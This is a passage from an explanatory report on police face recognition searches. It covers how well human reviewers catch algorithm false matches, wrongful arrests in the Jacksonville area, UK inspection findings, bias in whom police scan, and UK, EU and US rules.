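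Poor images probably make this worse. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that masks made reviewers less accurate and more dependent on the algorithm's answer, but no less confident.

Police reviewers often have to choose from a list of candidates, which is harder than judging one pair of faces. According to *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, Australian passport officers did no better than students at this task. Specialists do better but still make many mistakes. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 76% on a candidate-list test, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students.

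Most of these experiments used pairs chosen by researchers or errors they had planted. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) instead tested people on false matches made by four commercial algorithms. They showed 801 untrained people high-quality photographs without telling them what the algorithm had decided. At thresholds with an FMR between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, people missed 8.5% of the false matches. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, they missed 21%. The share missed also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy, so a buyer who relies on human review should test the reviewers with the product.

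A strict threshold still leaves fewer errors overall, because it removes far more false matches than reviewers miss. But the remaining false matches are harder for reviewers to catch. People accepted 67% of the true matches in the test, so a reviewer's "same person" had a likelihood ratio of about 8 for the easier false matches (67 ÷ 8.5) and only about 3 for the harder ones (67 ÷ 21). These figures are rough because the true matches were also unusually difficult pairs.

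### Why a search result also looks right to people

When a search returns an innocent look-alike, a reviewer or eyewitness judges the face on much the same resemblance that the software used. People and networks don't use identical cues, but in *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, pairs that a network scored as more similar also tended to look more alike to people.

The human opinion is therefore not independent of the search. Two pieces of evidence combine as

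LR of both = LR of the score × LR of the human opinion, given that score

The last factor has to come from tests on people whom the software already scores as similar, because tests on ordinary strangers will make it too high.

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, measured this effect with 104 students. The students first learned a man's face by sorting photographs, then viewed a line-up of six photographs, one at a time. In most line-ups, an innocent look-alike replaced the man. The look-alike was the top result when ArcFace searched a gallery of mugshots for the man. The other five photographs, called fillers, showed men who were less similar to him.

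| Gallery searched | Average cosine between the man and the look-alike | Students who picked the look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| 500 images | 0.18 | 8% |
| 5,000 images | 0.25 | 9% |
| 24,000 images | 0.41 | 20% |

In a fair line-up, witnesses should be no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than any one filler. With the largest gallery, students picked a filler 42% of the time, or about 8.5% on average for each of the five. They picked the look-alike more than twice as often as the average filler.

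When the right man was in the line-up, students picked him about 55% of the time. Picking the suspect therefore had an LR of about 7 when the look-alike came from the smallest gallery (55 ÷ 8), but less than 3 when he came from the largest (55 ÷ 20). In the earlier example, nothing but the score linked the suspect to the crime, and the odds that he was the right man were one to a thousand. A witness's choice with an LR of 2.7 would improve those odds only to about one to 370.

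The study used only eight target faces, all of black men, and the 20% represents 21 choices. The largest gallery came from a different version of the collection. The exact figures could easily change, but police databases are hundreds or thousands of times larger and should contain closer look-alikes. Argueta and colleagues also say that students were more confident when they picked someone after the largest search. This evidence is weaker, because confidence was not significantly higher than after the smallest search and the ratings included choices of fillers.

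A trained examiner who chooses the suspect from the candidate list may remove some look-alikes, but those who remain will be similar enough to convince an expert. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as a fingerprint or a phone's location, can support a match without this problem.

### What courts and forensic bodies accept

Forensic bodies treat a search result as a lead. SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, approved its *Position on Facial Recognition and Facial Comparison* in June 2022. It says that neither software nor a human comparison provides a positive identification, and requires agencies to use both only as investigative leads and to investigate further before making an arrest. American Psychological Association guidelines advise police to have evidence against a suspect before putting them in a line-up. Argueta and colleagues quote an Indiana law that now requires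 evidence beyond a face recognition result.

A human examiner usually gives the testimony in court. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed US standard, defines a forensic comparison as one that provides information for testimony. SWGDE expects examiners to describe the similarities and differences and to state the strength of their conclusion on a standard scale.

Geradts says that a verbal opinion is no longer enough for courts, because judges and defence lawyers want to know how strong the evidence is and how well the laboratory has validated its method. Laboratories are responding by reporting LRs from software. The EU's AI Act adds to the pressure by classifying AI that helps police assess the reliability of evidence as high-risk. *Forensic Facial Recognition Risk Management Workflow* (2026) recommends combining LRs with risk management so that the results are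 valid and admissible.

Some courts may not accept such figures. Faraldo Cabana (2023) describes many difficulties in using automated face recognition to secure convictions, some caused by the technology's shortcomings. A lawyer who receives an LR should ask which images and people the laboratory used for calibration, how the method performed for the suspect's group, and whether the police found the suspect through a face search.

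## How police have acted on matches and what the rules require

The UK government says that when police search the Police National Database for a face, a trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to check the result before anyone makes an arrest. In the United States, the steps vary between police forces. Officers often show a witness a line-up that includes a photograph of the possible match, then ask a judge for an arrest warrant.

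Both procedures rely on the later steps to catch a wrong candidate. Those steps failed in three recent cases from the Jacksonville area of Florida.

### Robert Dillon

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit against the police, which gives only his side and includes some details his lawyers inferred. However, prosecutors told Action News Jax, a local television station, that face recognition had helped police identify the wrong suspect in two cases, including his.

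The probe image was poor. On the morning after the incident, an officer used his phone to take two photographs, apparently of a computer screen showing the restaurant's surveillance video. The man's face in them was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The investigating officer sent pictures of the suspect to neighbouring forces, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a face recognition system. The investigating officer's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

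A score of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. His lawyers allege that the sergeant didn't pass on the number of candidates, their scores or any warning that the result was only a lead. The complaint doesn't name the system the sergeant searched. FACES, one system available to the sheriff's office, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that many images would return about 38 false matches on average.

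The investigating officer phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, which was unlikely for someone who lived 300 miles away. In January 2024, police showed the manager six photographs, including Dillon's, first one at a time and then all together. She said she was 100% sure that Dillon was the man. She had been busy during the incident and hadn't heard everything the man said to the girl. Police never showed the photographs to the girl.

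Two days later, an analyst found that number-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the three days around the incident. Dillon could have travelled in another car, so this didn't prove his innocence, but it was a reason to investigate further. The officer could also have looked for the regular customer in older surveillance video, or asked McDonald's for the records of an order the customer had apparently placed by phone or online. According to the complaint, the officer did neither.

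On 31 July 2024, after six months without an entry in the case record, the officer applied for a warrant. His application included the 93% match and the manager's choice. It left out the number-plate search, the manager's description of the man as a regular, the distance to Dillon's home, Dillon's denial and the poor quality of the images. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at his home that August. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay for his release. Good Morning America reported that prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but the complaint describes months of prosecution. It took him nearly a year to clear his record.

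### Jalil Richardson and "Nick"

In another case, a Jacksonville man bought a car, tried to register it and found out it was stolen. An investigator at the sheriff's office ran a face search using surveillance video of the sale and a fake identity card the seller had provided. The system returned Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, with a score of 85%.

The buyer and his brother, who had both spent about 30 minutes with the seller, separately picked Richardson from a photographic line-up. One judge signed an arrest warrant. At a hearing where Richardson had a lawyer, the buyer identified him again, and a second judge then found probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Richardson told Action News Jax that he spent over 50 days in the local jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he was at work in North Carolina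 at the time of the sale. He lost his job, home and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office says that face recognition was only one of its tools and rejects the phrase "police AI misidentification". Two witnesses and two judges supported the arrest, but the witnesses' choices were weaker confirmation than they seemed, because the software had selected Richardson for his resemblance to the seller. The buyer's identification at the hearing added even less, because he had already picked out Richardson's photograph.

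The office also called the similarity score "a probability rating" of how similar the two images' patterns are, which can be misunderstood in the same way as the "93% match" in Dillon's case. When the television station asked what score investigators need before they pursue a lead, the office said it was still working on an answer.

Jacksonville deputies arrested the third man, a father of two whom reporters call Nick, after a sting operation aimed at people soliciting children online. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the lead officer relied on face recognition instead of fully investigating the crime. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that the case cost Nick $45,000 and that a court separated him from his daughter. The state attorney's office keeps a list of officers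 whose testimony may be unreliable, but it left this officer off because the list generally covers dishonesty and arrests, not mistakes.

Dillon's complaint, filed before Nick's case became public, counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face searches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the look-alike from a set of photographs. The true number is probably higher, because cases can take years to become public. Police arrested one Oklahoma woman in June 2021, and her case didn't become public until April 2026. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of arrests that followed a face search.

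### What a more accurate model would have changed

A better model might have prevented these arrests by ranking the real offender above the innocent man, if the offender was in the database, or by giving everyone a low score if he wasn't. A low score helps only if the search has a threshold or an officer understands what the score means.

The table lists the main failures in the Dillon and Richardson cases.

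| Failure | Would a more accurate model have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| The search returned an innocent man | Possibly |
| Police apparently searched with phone photographs of a screen | No, although a better model might have coped better with them |
| Officers passed on a score without explaining it | No |
| Witnesses picked the look-alike | Only if the search had not returned him |
| Police didn't establish where the man was at the time | No |
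| The warrant application left out evidence in the man's favour | No |

More accurate software would still reduce wrongful arrests, because it would give police fewer false matches to mishandle. But any look-alikes it did return may be harder for people to reject. Police would then depend even more on evidence unrelated to the face. Timesheets cleared Richardson, and a few phone calls about Dillon's whereabouts might have cleared him before his arrest.

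### What inspectors found in the UK

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published a report on retrospective searches on 11 November 2026. UK forces ran about 250,000 of these searches in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) gives a figure of 291,341 in its account of the inspection, which is about a year of searches at the Home Office's earlier rate of 25,000 a month.

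Inspectors quoted by Bot Mutiny found that some investigators didn't know that search results "were intelligence rather than evidence". Police can use intelligence to direct an investigation, but they need to make further enquiries before they act against anyone. Some investigators made too few enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

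Some users also uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. Police had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. Keeping them enlarges the gallery and puts people who should no longer be in it at risk of a false match.

Inspectors found serious overreliance in only a few cases, so the report isn't evidence that wrongful arrests are common. But with this many searches, a mistake in one search in 1,000 would mean about 290 mistakes a year. The findings also weaken the Home Office's main defence of its biased algorithm, that trained people check every match. That defence doesn't work if an investigator believes the match is already evidence.

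According to an official report, staff in New York also skipped a required check in about a third of some 26,000 searches.

In December 2025, the data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* that it had learned of the national algorithm's bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

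In its 2026 audits, which included retrospective searches by Leicestershire Police, the ICO found both good practice and areas for improvement. In August it published a wider report that found mixed compliance in a sample of forces, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. These audits mainly check whether forces follow data protection law, so a good result doesn't mean a force's searches are accurate.

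### Whom police choose to scan

Software with equal error rates can still harm one group more than another if police use it on that group more often. A person's risk of a false match is roughly

risk = average number of scans per person × false positive identification rate (FPIR)

Suppose officers in a town scan 1% of white residents and 3% of black residents once each, with an FPIR of 1 in 1,000 for both groups. About one in 100,000 white residents and three in 100,000 black residents will get a false match. If the FPIR were also twice as high for black residents, they would face six times the risk. An algorithm with an FPIR of 1 in 10,000 for both groups would cut false matches by 90%, but black residents would still face three times the risk because officers scan them at three times the rate.

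Tests such as those by the National Physical Laboratory can't show whether police scan some demographic groups more than others, because the testers decide who takes part. A police force can measure this by recording the demographic group of everyone it scans, not only those who trigger an alert. For each group, false alerts per scan then measure the software's errors, and scans per person measure how heavily police scan that group. The second rate is harder to judge fairly, because a town's residents may differ from the people who were on the street when officers were working.

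If officers scan one group more often but correctly find a wanted person in a smaller share of those scans, they may be using weaker grounds to pick people from that group.

This matters most when officers choose individuals to scan. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, some UK forces are trying operator-initiated facial recognition, in which officers stop a suspect in the street and compare their face with a watchlist. With fixed cameras, police instead choose where to place the cameras and whom to include on the watchlist. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over both choices.

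In a retrospective search, members of a group that police arrest more often are more likely to appear as wrong candidates, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, because the group has more faces in the UK gallery.

### Arguments for and against police use

Police and the Home Office argue that face recognition catches offenders faster. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications typically took minutes with retrospective searches and about 14 days without them. It also describes a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police used CCTV images, including some from the bus, to arrest him within 48 hours, and a court later jailed him for life. In November 2026 the Home Office said the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. Jacques reports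 that Mark Rowley, head of the Metropolitan Police, calls his force's live cameras "a game-changer".

The examples are good evidence that a search can be quick and sometimes solve a serious crime, but they don't show how many of these offenders police would have caught anyway. A wrong identification can also be just as fast as a correct one, and the time to an identification doesn't include the enquiries needed to check it.

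Some officials who oversee the police support the use of face recognition but criticise how forces introduced it. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said that police had started using the national database's face search without adequate safeguards (APCC, 2025).

Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, told Action News Jax that the technology is "too dangerous for law enforcement to be using at all". He pointed out that most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are people of colour, and black people are the largest group. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which keeps the list Schwartz cited, is helping Dillon with his lawsuit. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) accuses police of concealing evidence that Dillon could not have committed the crime.

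Dillon's case gives some support to a ban, because the Jacksonville Beach police already had a written policy that described search results as "strictly investigative leads". But a more detailed policy might have worked. According to the complaint, the existing one covered only the FACES system and didn't explain how to judge image quality, what other evidence to obtain or what to tell a judge.

Others argue that bans stop police and regulators from learning how to use the technology safely. In a response to the Home Office's consultation, the legal scholar Asress Gikay (2026) writes that earlier proposals for bans would have prevented two independent tests for bias and over 900 arrests of wanted people in a single year. Gikay also argues that bans prevent regulators from gathering the evidence they need to design safeguards.

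This argument is stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. The National Physical Laboratory found the bias in the national database's algorithm by testing it on photographs of volunteers, which a ban on operational use could still allow. But inspectors had to examine real police work to learn that investigators mistake leads for evidence or upload unsuitable images. Real searches put innocent people at risk of wrongful arrest, though a small, closely supervised trial would put fewer of them at risk than national use would.

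### Current and proposed rules

The UK has no single law on police face recognition. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, forces using it live must follow College of Policing guidance and general laws on data protection, human rights, equality and police powers. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that searches of stored images are lawful in Scotland, although neither Scotland nor the UK as a whole has primary legislation specifically governing them.

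On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) set out plans for a law that would give police specific powers and obligations and create an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government describes its proposals as "high-level", and they don't bind police until Parliament passes a law. In research by the ICO, 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use, while 35% named officer training and 33% safeguards against bias.

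The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for live face recognition than for retrospective searches. Since 2 February 2025, police in the EU have been allowed to use live recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They normally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority, and their country must have a law allowing such use.

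The Act treats retrospective searches as high-risk. Its rules for these searches were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Police will then need permission, within 48 hours at the latest, to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They will not need permission for a first attempt to identify an unknown suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, so a search like the one that produced Dillon's name could go ahead without it.

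Dillon's complaint lists at least 20 US jurisdictions that have banned police use of face recognition, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont. Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict it. Other places regulate what police may do with a result. The table compares several rules.

| Rule | Accuracy and testing | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| UK, live use | Guidance suggests an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. The *Bridges* ruling requires forces to take reasonable steps to check for bias. | An officer decides whether to act on an alert. |
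| UK, retrospective searches | Equality law also applies, but no specific law sets an error rate. | Results are intelligence, and officers must make further enquiries. |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers must state the system's accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum figure. | Two trained people must confirm a match, unless the law exempts police. Police may not take a harmful legal decision based only on the result. |
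| Washington state law | Suppliers must allow independent tests of accuracy and of differences between groups. | A result can't be the only basis for probable cause. |
| Detroit and Indiana | The limits on arrests don't set an error rate. | Police can't make an arrest based only on a result followed by a photographic line-up. |

A rule against relying on the search result alone would probably not have prevented the arrests of Dillon and Richardson, because in both cases police also had a witness who picked the man from photographs. The rule in Detroit and Indiana requires evidence besides the search and the line-up. It would probably have blocked Dillon's arrest, because the warrant application relied on those two things.

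Richardson's case is less clear because the sheriff's office says it had "other evidence" but hasn't said what it was. Even under the Detroit and Indiana rule, an officer might add a weak piece of evidence and go ahead. A requirement to check where the suspect was at the time of the crime and tell the judge the result would be harder to treat as a formality. Under that requirement, the judge would have learned about Dillon's number-plate search, and police might have found Richardson's timesheets before they arrested him.
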